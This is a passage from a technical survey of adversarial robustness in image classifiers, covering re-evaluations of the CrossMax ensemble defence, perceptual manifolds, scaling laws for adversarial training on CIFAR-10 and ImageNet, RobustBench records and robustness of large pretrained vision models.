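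CrossMax combines the predictions of a network's layers so that an attack that causes a large error in one layer can't determine the output, as it could if the predictions were averaged. Attacks on the resulting classifier produced recognisable features of the target class.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their defence, without adversarial training, reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best adversarially trained networks on RobustBench reached 73.71% and 42.67%. Adding light adversarial training to the defence raised its accuracy to about 78% and 51%. The defence's CIFAR-10 figures came from only 128 test images, so the 72% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

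In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its official code and attacked it again. In the table, each row after AutoAttack adds one change to the attack. The figures are percentages of 100 test pictures, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
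| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Built on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradients averaged over random runs | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps, more averaging, another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the largest single drop in accuracy came from building the attack on a copy of the defence that replaced CrossMax with a plain average, then using the result against the real defence. CrossMax had been masking the gradient. The random noise also masked it, because each run of the network gave a different gradient.

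Two standard checks would have revealed the problem. The first, a plot of the loss around a picture, was full of sharp spikes, where gradient methods easily get stuck. For the second, the testers retrained the last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example close to it, but the original attack found one for only 60% of the pictures.

The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack had exceeded its budget. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the 8/255 limit to the change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues corrected the code, and the table gives the corrected results.

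With a correctly bounded attack, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that used all 54 layers. The re-evaluation did not cover the largest ensembles or the adversarially trained ones, whose weights were not public. Those versions may be somewhat more robust than the table suggests, but 20% is less than half of the original 48%.

This result refutes the hypothesis as a general rule. An earlier defence, ME-Net, also had recognisable gradients but little robustness. Fort and Lakshminarayanan offer a possible explanation. When they wrote a perturbation as a sum of patterns at several resolutions, attacks on ordinary pretrained classifiers produced recognisable pictures too. A recognisable picture can therefore come from how the search combines coarse and fine patterns, even if the network is easy to fool with other changes.

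### Robustness off the data manifold

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer an explanation for why robust networks tend to have recognisable gradients. They treat photographs as lying on a thin curved surface, called the data manifold, within the space of possible pixel values. A small step along the surface turns one plausible photograph into another, perhaps with a slightly longer ear. A step at right angles to the surface adds something no photograph would contain, such as speckle.

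They prove that a network's gradient lies along the manifold exactly when the network is relatively insensitive to small random changes off it. The argument is short. A small change u alters the output f by about ∇f · u. If u is random noise with variance σ² in every value, the average squared change in output is σ²‖∇f‖². The part of the noise that lies off the manifold contributes σ²‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the off-manifold part of the gradient. The off-manifold share of the network's sensitivity is therefore

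‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

This is also the share of the gradient that lies off the manifold. For example, if the gradient has length 3 along the manifold and length 1 away from it, both shares are 1/(9 + 1), or 10%.

Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, so it is not obvious why it should reduce sensitivity off the data manifold more than sensitivity along it. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a classifier needs sensitivity only along the manifold, where the classes differ, so training can remove the rest without causing more mistakes on the training pictures. They prove this for simple linear models but rely on experiments for deep networks.

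The relevant surface may be even smaller than the data manifold. In a task where the background says nothing about the class, a Bayes-optimal classifier, which has perfect knowledge of the data, would ignore the background. Srinivas and colleagues prove that this classifier's gradient covers only the informative part of the picture. They also added an irrelevant letter A to MNIST digits, in an experiment inspired by *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* by Shah, Jain and Netrapalli. Compared with an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit.

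They also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods, each at many strengths. Another network estimated which directions lie along the manifold. To measure how recognisable a gradient was, they computed its LPIPS similarity to the direction in which a diffusion model would change the picture to make it more probable. As the strength of robust training rose, the networks passed through three regimes:

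- Weak robustness: the network is accurate but more sensitive to random changes off the manifold than along it. Its gradients look like noise.
- Bayes-aligned robustness: sensitivity off the manifold has fallen below sensitivity along it, and accuracy is still good. The gradients are at their most recognisable.
- Excessive robustness: the network has also become insensitive to changes along the manifold. Accuracy falls steeply, and the gradients become less recognisable again.

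On this account, a network can be too robust, because one that ignores changes along the manifold ignores real differences between objects. Standard benchmarks measure resistance to all changes of a given size and do not separate changes along the manifold from changes off it.

The theorem's limits help explain why "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" failed. The theorem covers tiny random changes, whereas an attacker picks the worst change and makes it as large as the budget permits. It also concerns the gradient's direction, not its length, so a network can have a gradient that lies entirely along the manifold and still be so sensitive that a small step changes its answer.

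### Perturbations that change what people see

If robust networks rely on features that people also use, attacks on those networks should also affect people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this with 119 online participants in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. Each trial showed a picture for a fifth of a second and asked the participant to choose one of nine animal categories, such as dog, bird or crab. They generated the perturbations with four ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They did not use human responses to guide the search for perturbations.

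Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. When the perturbations came from the network trained at a budget of 3, with an attack budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original picture. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Blending in part of a real picture from the target category, within the same budget, did not have this effect. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the short display does not explain the result.

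People were still harder to fool than the networks. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to cause the same error rate in people as in a second network of the same type, trained from a different random start. Perturbations from robust networks also transferred better to such a second network than those from ordinary networks.

Gaziv and colleagues call a budget of 30 small because random noise of that size does not disrupt people's perception and two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart. But 30 is large by the standards of adversarial training. For pictures of this size, RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 length of at most about 6, a fifth of 30. Even with the most effective network, people chose the target category more than 10% of the time only once the budget reached about 9.

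The experiment therefore shows that at budgets larger than the usual ImageNet one, the original label may no longer be the right answer, even if random noise of the same size would be harmless. A network that kept the original label on all of those pictures would disagree with most people. This result does not justify the errors networks make at the usual budget.

Smaller changes may sometimes have this effect on low-resolution pictures. Fort showed a lecture audience two CIFAR-100 pictures, one of a house and one of a sea, each attacked within 8/255. Given a short list of classes, the audience mostly chose road and mountain, as the network did. Two selected pictures cannot show how common this is. People may also disagree about such pictures. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) studies those differences using images from the boundaries between a network's classes.

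### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, ask how large a part of the space of possible pictures a network assigns to each class. They define the perceptual manifold of class c as every input to which the network gives that class a high probability:

PM = { x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

D is the number of pixel values in an image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The hypothesis is that adversarial examples exist because the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class fills almost the whole D-dimensional space. Any picture of a dog would then be close to some picture that the network confidently calls a cat, even if people see only a dog or noise in that second picture.

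To sample the set, they start from uniform random noise and take gradient steps that raise the log-probability of class c, clipping pixel values to the range 0 to 1 after each step. They stop when the probability passes 0.9 and keep the result. For CIFAR-10, they use up to a million samples per class.

They then estimate the dimension in two ways. The participation ratio measures over how many directions the samples spread:

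PR = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

The λ_j are the eigenvalues of the samples' covariance matrix, and each is the variance along one of D perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, PR is 10²/10 = 10. If one of those ten directions has nine times the variance of each of the other nine, PR falls to 18²/90 = 3.6.

The other estimate uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. In a space of d dimensions, the second neighbour is typically farther away than the first by a factor of 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for two dimensions but only 1.035 for twenty. The estimate is the value of d that best fits the distribution of the ratio between the two distances. For high dimensions, this method needs an impossibly large number of samples, so its results are lower bounds.

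| Network | Pixel values | PR of samples | PR of natural pictures | Nearest-neighbour estimate, samples | Nearest-neighbour estimate, natural pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 3,072 | 3,060 | 10 | at least 500 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust | 3,072 | 250 | 10 | at least 150 | 24 |
| CLIP, small pictures | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, full size | 150,528 | over 135,000 | 20 | at least 3,450 | 45 |
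| ImageNet, ordinary | 150,528 | over 130,000 | 20 | not measured | not measured |

The researchers call the gap between networks and people "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. Even the most robust networks have a participation ratio about 25 times that of natural images.

#### Dimension and distance

A simplified model connects dimension with vulnerability. Suppose that the manifold is a d-dimensional ellipsoid whose centre is a random point c. The average squared distance to it from another random point x is about

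(D − d)/6 + max{ 0, √(d/6) − R }²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The 6 appears because each pixel value of x and c has a variance of 1/12, so their difference has a variance of 1/6. In D − d directions the ellipsoid has no width, and the whole difference remains. The second term covers points that lie beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the other d directions.

For CIFAR-10, the first term gives:

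- d = 20: (3,072 − 20)/6 ≈ 509
- d = 3,060: (3,072 − 3,060)/6 = 2

Two random points have an average squared distance of 512, and a 20-dimensional manifold is hardly closer to a random point than another random point is. For a 3,060-dimensional manifold, the first term of the squared distance almost disappears. An attack within 8/255 can cover a squared distance of at most about 3. In the researchers' simulation, the total squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50 for an ellipsoid that has full dimension but does not fill the space.

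Salvatore and colleagues tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from RobustBench. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional manifolds. As dimension fell, the squared distance from random noise to the manifold rose from close to zero to about 600. Searches that started from natural pictures gave slightly shorter distances but a similar ranking of the networks. The same trends held in ImageNet networks for nine classes.

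Samples from an ordinary network and from one with 43% robust accuracy looked like noise. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the three classes with the lowest dimensions (participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80) produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer. But even in the most robust networks, the main directions of variation matched those of natural pictures little better than chance.

#### CLIP

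CLIP learns to match pictures with captions instead of sorting them into fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues define its manifold differently, as the set of all pictures whose internal representation has a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with that of a text such as "a photo of a cat". The manifold for a meaningless string of letters had about the same dimension as the manifold for a real description, and samples from both looked like noise.

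The threshold makes this result harder to interpret, because real photographs typically score only about 0.3 for simple descriptions. An ordinary photograph of a cat would fall below it and so would not belong to CLIP's cat manifold. The experiment shows a striking weakness, that noise-like pictures can score far higher than photographs, but these pictures are much more extreme than those CLIP usually handles.

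#### How strong the evidence is

Using the same threshold of 0.9 for every classifier also biases the comparison towards the hypothesis. Ordinary networks often give the correct class of a test picture a probability of at least 95%, while robust ones give it 60% to 70%. The threshold therefore admits typical pictures for an ordinary network but only unusually clear ones for a robust network. This stricter condition leaves a smaller set, and the search has to move farther from noise to reach it. Some of the fall in dimension may therefore reflect lower confidence rather than better perception. The ImageNet threshold of 0.8 has the same problem. Repeating the measurements with a threshold matched to each network's usual confidence would show how large the effect is.

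The sampling method is also a concern because, if the search barely changes the starting noise, the samples will have nearly the same dimension as noise. A million pictures of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the 3,060 for the ordinary network. The 3,060 figure does show that confident "cats" exist very close to nearly any noise picture. But the short distance and the high dimension are partly the same observation, so the two confirmed predictions are not independent.

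The simplified model also doesn't explain why some attacks still work on robust networks. For d = 250, its first term is 470, nearly as large as for d = 20 and far more than the squared distance of 3 that an attacker can cover. Yet attacks succeed on about a fifth of the pictures that the best network classifies correctly. One reason is that an attack only needs to make a wrong class the most probable one, not raise its probability to 90%, so many successful adversarial examples probably lie outside every perceptual manifold.

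Finally, comparing 18 networks can establish a correlation but not its cause. The more robust networks also differ in size, training data and training method, any of which might affect both dimension and robustness. The researchers avoided networks with gradient masking, and their search failed for one class in each of two robust networks. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to lower the dimension of its manifolds. Training a network to do so while keeping everything else the same, as Ganz and colleagues did with gradients, would test whether dimension itself makes networks vulnerable.

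## Scaling laws for adversarially trained image classifiers

Adversarially trained networks become more robust as they get larger and train on more images, but each further gain takes much more computation. Researchers describe this relationship with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts performance from model size, data and computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) gives the most detailed scaling law for robustness. It examines why robust classification remained unsolved on CIFAR-10, a small and well-studied dataset, and whether more computation would be enough to solve it.

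### The training runs

Bartoldson and colleagues trained wide residual networks in eight sizes, with 6, 9, 20, 53, 122, 178, 267 and 316 million parameters. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used image generators to produce as many as 100 million synthetic ones. With few exceptions, a network saw each image only once.

They also varied the quality of the generated pictures, measured by FID (Fréchet inception distance). FID compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, and a score of 0 means a perfect match. Three generators, one of them at five settings, gave seven levels of quality, with scores from 35.54, the worst, to 1.65. The runs covered 233 combinations of network and dataset.

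Every run used TRADES with ten PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. The researchers tested the networks by attacking the CIFAR-10 test images with 40 PGD steps and recording the loss and accuracy. This attack takes much less compute than AutoAttack and usually gives an accuracy about one percentage point higher.

### The fitted formula

The main formula has three terms:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

L is the loss on the test pictures, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss due to the limited number of pictures. E′ is a floor that remains however large N and D become. Earlier researchers had used the same form for language models with ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues added the quality of the pictures, which changes two of the constants:

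- B′ = B × (1 + FID)^ζ
- E′ = E × (1 + FID)^ε

The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28. Lower-quality images raise the minimum achievable loss because ε is positive. They also shrink the part of the loss that more images can remove, because ζ is negative, so generating more of them helps less.

A second fit, a straight line, converts loss into accuracy:

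robust accuracy = 125.75% − 74.96% × L

The best network in the study had 366 million parameters and saw 500 million training images, counting repeats. For an FID of 1.65, the formula gives a loss of about 0.70 and a robust accuracy of 73.6%. The table breaks down the remaining 26 percentage points of error by cause.

| Cause | Loss | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Limited network size | 0.06 | 4.4 |
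| Limited number of pictures | 0.08 | 5.6 |
| Imperfect pictures | 0.08 | 6.1 |
| Floor with perfect pictures | 0.48 | 10.2 |

The network actually scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. It was larger than any network used to fit the formula and trained on five times as many images as the largest dataset in the fit, so the result tests how well the formula extrapolates. The match is partly luck, though. AutoAttack usually gives a lower score than the PGD attack used to fit the formula, but the final run also included one real image for every seven synthetic ones, which probably raised the score.

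The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and training images. Since α and β are nearly equal, the two should grow at about the same rate. The previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a 79-million-parameter network on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. The smaller network was better at this budget, although theory gives reasons to expect that robustness needs more parameters.

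### The cost of a run

The researchers estimate the computation for a training run in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers:

FLOPs ≈ 7,822 × N × D

The usual estimate of a language model's training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text). Adversarial training accounts for a factor of about 9 in the 1,300-fold difference between this estimate and the one for adversarially trained image classifiers. The rest comes from the kind of network.

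The natural unit here is the forward pass, one run of the network on one picture. An ordinary training step costs about 3 forward passes, one to compute the output and the equivalent of two to compute the gradient for the weights. An adversarial step costs about 27:

- 21 to build the attack: one pass on the original picture, then ten PGD steps that each need a forward pass and a gradient for the picture
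- 2 to compute the outputs for the original and attacked pictures
- 4 to compute the gradient for the weights from both pictures

The remaining factor comes from convolution. A convolutional network uses each weight at many positions in the image, whereas a language model uses each weight about once per token, which takes 2 FLOPs. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that a wide residual network with 266 million parameters uses 77.6 billion FLOPs for one forward pass, or about 290 per parameter. Multiplying 290 by 27 gives roughly 7,800. Ordinary training of the same network would take about 870 × N × D FLOPs.

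By this formula, the run behind the 73.71% network took about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOPs.

### A ceiling near 90%

With an infinitely large network and dataset and perfect images, the loss would fall to E = 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of 89.8%. With images from the best generator in the study, the minimum loss is 0.56 and the maximum robust accuracy is about 84%. Better generators would therefore raise a limit that more computation cannot.

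Robust accuracy approaches its ceiling slowly. With the best split between model size and data, ten times as much computation removes about 24% of the loss above the floor, which would raise the record network's accuracy from about 74% to 76%. Reaching 80% with training images of the same quality would take about 7 × 10^24 FLOPs, nearly 5,000 times as many as the record run.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy would take about 10^30 FLOPs, even with unlimited perfect training images. That is about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the AI chips of the time. The estimate is very rough. With the published constants, their formula gives 89% accuracy at 10^30 FLOPs and never quite reaches 90.46%, their figure for human accuracy. Because human accuracy is so close to the formula's maximum, a tiny change in the constants can make the estimate much smaller or infinite.

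The ceiling depends partly on the choice of formula. The researchers also fitted the data in two other ways, and the three fits diverge when extrapolated far enough. The table shows each fit's prediction for a training run of 10^25 FLOPs using images with an FID of 1.76. The accuracies come from the same linear conversion as before.

| Fit | Predicted loss | Floor | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
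| Power law for the best loss at each level of computation | 0.50 | none | 88% |
| Main formula | 0.61 | 0.56 | 80% |
| Formula with a different quality term | 0.63 | 0.55 | 79% |

The simple power law has no floor, so its prediction already falls below the minimum built into the other two fits. The three fits still roughly agree at about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOPs, the compute used by the largest run in the main grid, so the training runs alone are not enough to determine which is right. With perfect images, the third fit puts the ceiling at about 87%.

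The conversion to accuracy adds more doubt. The straight line fits the trained networks very well, but none of them came close to 90% accuracy, and the line may not stay straight that far.

### How people did on the same pictures

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked pictures no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this with the 2,629 attacked test pictures that the record network got wrong. Three people assigned each picture to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and marked their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4 served as a fourth rater for the attacked pictures.

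People classified about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly, and GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. If people also got the other 7,371 test pictures right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The researchers treat this as an upper bound because people would probably make at least a few mistakes on the rest.

A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. 727 of the pictures failed this test. In 39% of those, most of the raters made the same mistake as the network. For example, the attack had turned a horse into a fairly convincing dog. The others were too unclear to show any particular object.

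Part of the network's shortfall comes from the benchmark. Of the 26.3 points it loses, 7.3 come from invalid pictures, and a perfect score would require it to disagree with most people. Dropping those pictures raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, but it also raises the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap stays at about 17 points, so invalid pictures don't explain why the network does worse than people.

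The study is small, and all three raters were members of the research team who knew the dataset and the purpose of the experiment. The rule for validity is also partly arbitrary. A stricter rule requiring two of the three raters to agree with the label would reject more images, and a rater guessing among ten classes will sometimes be right by luck.

I would be careful about the agreement between the two figures near 90%, because the formula describes a network with unlimited computation, while the raters saw attacks on a network with 74% robust accuracy. Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on robust networks affect people more than attacks on ordinary ones. Attacks on a much more robust network might therefore produce more invalid pictures, which would lower the human figure. The attacker also chose every change to fool the network, so any effect on the raters was a side effect.

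Invalid pictures can also appear during training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that the weaker ten-step training attack changed into something between a horse and a dog. The network is still trained to label it a horse, although a person might not. They did not measure how often this happens or how much it harms training.

### What a fitted curve can predict

Debenedetti and colleagues had tried a simpler fit a few months earlier. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 and varied the size, the loss function, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether the data included a million synthetic pictures. They then took the best network at each level of computation and fitted

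robust accuracy = 50.86 × (computation)^0.01

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much computation multiplies robust accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. The researchers concluded that computation alone was a very inefficient way to make networks robust, and they recommended work on extra data and new methods.

The next year's results show how such a curve can fail. One of Debenedetti and colleagues' largest networks, with 266 million parameters, reached 59.92%. According to the curve, getting from there to 73.71% would take about a billion times as much computation, but the run that set that record used only about 35 times as much, by Bartoldson and colleagues' formula. That run used 300 million different synthetic images instead of one million, and they were of better quality. The curve did not include either change. Debenedetti and colleagues had noticed that networks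 trained with synthetic data improved faster with computation than those trained without it.

Their curve also has no upper limit. If the exponent is exactly 0.01, the curve passes 100%, which is impossible, at about 10^22 times the computation of their best network. The fit captures the trend among those 320 networks reasonably well (R² = 0.76), but it can't be used to estimate limits far beyond them.

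Bartoldson and colleagues' formula does better partly because it separates model size, number of images and image quality. It predicted the losses for two quality levels left out of the fit, and its prediction was close for a network trained with about six times the computation of the largest run in the grid. Reaching 10^30 FLOPs would take about 700 million times as much computation as that network used. The formula is useful for planning the next few training runs, but it cannot predict the effect of a new architecture or training method because it is based only on wide residual networks trained with TRADES.

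The curve also describes loss under one threat model and a fixed attacker, 40-step PGD at 8/255, so it doesn't show how the same networks would perform against warping, a larger perturbation budget or a much longer attack search. It predicts an average, so a forecast of 80% robust accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness on any particular image.

Details of training can matter as much as a tenfold increase in computation. Debenedetti and colleagues trained a network with a published recipe that had originally produced a score of 63.58%, but theirs scored 59.92%. They checked their code and settings carefully and could not close the gap. According to their scaling curve, closing it with computation alone would take more than 100 times as much.

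### Web-scale training on ImageNet

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, used much larger networks and datasets in experiments on ImageNet. Their largest network was a vision transformer with a billion parameters, and their largest dataset, DataComp-1B, has about 1.3 billion web images.

The researchers made this feasible by training in two stages. In the long first stage, the network trains on small images, 84 or 112 pixels wide, under weak attacks of one or two PGD steps. In the short second stage, it trains on images 224 pixels wide under three-step attacks. In a test on a smaller network, cutting the width from 224 to 112 in the first stage reduced computation by three quarters and robust accuracy by only 2 points. The researchers estimate that training the largest network on full-size images under strong attacks throughout would have required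 about 20 times as much computation.

Web images have captions but no class labels, so the network learned to match each adversarially perturbed image to its caption's embedding from a frozen CLIP text encoder.

The table shows how the results changed with the network and the data. The networks range from ViT-B, the smallest, to ViT-H. The first stage accounts for nearly all the images seen, many of them more than once. Robust accuracy is measured against a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 4/255.

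| Network | Data added to ImageNet | Pictures seen in first stage | Computation (first row = 1) | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 256 million | 1 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L | none | 256 million | 3.4 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H | none | 256 million | 11 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 3.4 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 6.8 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
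| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 16 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 18 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 77 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

Making the model larger soon stopped helping much unless the training data grew too. With only ImageNet's 1.3 million images, going from ViT-L to ViT-H more than tripled the computation but raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points. With ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many images, the same change added 2.2 points. ViT-L also gained 1.4 points from ImageNet-21K's more varied images, even though it processed the same total number during training, counting repeats.

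This fits the pattern on CIFAR-10, where a larger network needs more data to be worth training. Wang and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau, but they didn't fit a formula, and several things change at once in the last rows of the table. A single run at the largest scale isn't enough to show where a curve would flatten.

After a final round of training on images 336 pixels wide, the billion-parameter network correctly classified 83.9% of unaltered images and 71.0% under AutoAttack. The previous best under AutoAttack was 59.6%, from a network that used about a twelfth of the computation. The 71.0% is not comparable to the similar CIFAR-10 record because the ImageNet perturbation limit of 4/255 is half as large.

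Robustness to unseen attacks also improved. The network had trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, yet it reached 70.4% under ℓ2 attacks and 46.7% under ℓ1 attacks, compared with 56.2% and 33.8% for the best earlier ℓ∞-trained networks. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, enlarging a ConvNeXt from 29 million to 89 million parameters had hardly changed these scores, so the extra data probably accounts for much of the improvement.

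Image size may also explain some of it. When a large ConvNeXt processed images 320 pixels wide instead of 224, its accuracy rose from 47.0% to 56.2% under ℓ2 attacks and from 22.2% to 33.8% under ℓ1 attacks, with no extra training. Wang and colleagues did not test fog, warping or patches.

### The records in 2026

The CIFAR-10 record has barely changed since 2024, and in April 2026 Bartoldson and colleagues' network was still first on RobustBench. A version modified with MeanSparse, which removes small variations in a trained network's internal features, has a higher AutoAttack score of 75.28%. But the modification also makes the gradient less useful to an attacker. When testers used an attack that replaces the gradient with an approximation, the score fell to 73.10%, below the original network's.

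MeanSparse's score also fell on CIFAR-100, from 44.78% under AutoAttack to 42.25% under the stronger attack, so RobustBench ranks it below a 2023 network with about 42.7%.

The highest published ImageNet score appears to be 71.54% under AutoAttack, from Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*. They used larger networks and synthetic images, after finding that the training loss tended to oscillate and cause overfitting. Their score is only half a point above Wang and colleagues' result. Scores on RobustBench's ImageNet list are lower. The top entry was a MeanSparse network with 62.12% when Bunzel (2026) analysed the list in July 2026 for *VanillaBench*. That score is from AutoAttack alone, and the drops on the other two datasets are a good reason to distrust it. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024.

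The large synthetic datasets behind these records may be flawed. *Rethinking RobustBench* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that synthetic training pictures resemble the test pictures much more closely than the original training pictures do. With hundreds of millions of samples, a generator will produce near-copies of many test pictures by chance. Robustness improved most on the test pictures with the closest matches, and training on the most similar 1% of the synthetic pictures could work about as well as training on all of them.

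If Pan and colleagues are right, part of the benefit of a larger D comes from covering the test set rather than from learning a more general kind of robustness. This can happen even if the generator has never seen the test images, and new images from the same source might benefit just as much. Images from other sources would have fewer near-copies in the training data, so the CIFAR-10 scaling law may overestimate robustness on them.

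### Accuracy on unaltered pictures

Papers on robustness usually compare a new network with earlier robust networks, which hides how much accuracy on unaltered images the new network loses. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with normally trained networks. The table gives the average gap in that accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Average accuracy | Gap to best ordinary network | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap to same architecture |
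|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The last column is the fairest measure of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean images. The best ordinary networks often have newer designs and much more training data, so the gap to them has several causes. The last column is still approximate, because Bunzel took the ordinary networks' accuracies from published sources instead of retraining the networks, and an exact match was available for only about half of the models.

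The averages also include many old models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% accuracy on unaltered images, about 6 points below the best ordinary network. For the ten most robust CIFAR-100 networks, the gap is still 21 points. The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the dataset, so a result on CIFAR-10 alone can make it look small.

Adversarial training seems to reduce accuracy on unaltered images less when networks and datasets are larger. In Wang and colleagues' runs, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73.0% to 83.3% while robust accuracy rose from 52.5% to 68.2%. Their billion-parameter network, which is not among Bunzel's 30 ImageNet models, scores 83.9%, 7.1 points below the best ordinary network's 91.0%. The smallest such gap among the 30 models is 9.5 points.

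## Comparisons of large pretrained vision and vision-language models

Developers usually train large vision models without adversarial examples because adversarial training takes so much computation. Among these models, larger ones make fewer mistakes on pictures with random or fixed alterations, but gradient-based attacks have defeated them at every size in recent tests. Adversarial training can give such models substantial robustness, especially if it starts early in training and uses captioned pictures.

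### Thirty-six models under fixed alterations

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 released image models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The models had trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. Some had learned from class labels, some from captions, as CLIP does, and some from pictures alone, such as the DINOv2 family. The researchers tested how well they classified ImageNet pictures after six kinds of alteration:

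- random changes to hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- a mask of circles laid over the picture at four strengths
- masks of polygons in various arrangements
- objects cut out and placed on a black or noisy background
- noise, blur, weather effects and digital faults at five levels of severity
- paintings, sketches and other artistic versions of the same objects

They averaged the attack success rate within each kind and then across all six. A straight line fitted to the results gives

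attack success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(parameters)

The rate falls from about 34% at 100 million parameters to 21% at a billion, a drop of 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in size, or about 4 points per doubling. This trend would reach zero at roughly 35 billion parameters, so it cannot hold far beyond the models in the study.

A similar fit for data gives a fall of only 3.2 points per tenfold increase in training images. Larger models also tended to have more training data (correlation 0.59), so the researchers fitted both together. The effect of size then barely changed, at 12.5 points per tenfold increase, while the effect of data fell to 0.5 points.

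### What else differs between released models

The combined fit adjusts for the number of pictures, but released models also differ in architecture, training method, image resolution and data quality. Developers chose these together, so no fit to these 36 models can fully separate their effects.

Models of equal size differ widely. Four CLIP models with 428 million parameters had average attack success rates between 18.5% and 27.1%. On the fitted line, that 8.6-point gap corresponds to more than four times as many parameters. The number of training images doesn't explain the gap, since the best of the four and another with a rate of 24.0% both trained on about 2 billion. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest rate overall, 10.3%, which is about half what the line predicts for its size. It trained on 142 million carefully selected images. The best models trained on 155 times as many came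 close to its rate but didn't match it.

Even the parameter counts are not quite comparable. CLIP's 428 million parameters include a text encoder, which processes the class names. An ordinary vision transformer about the same size as CLIP's image encoder has 307 million.

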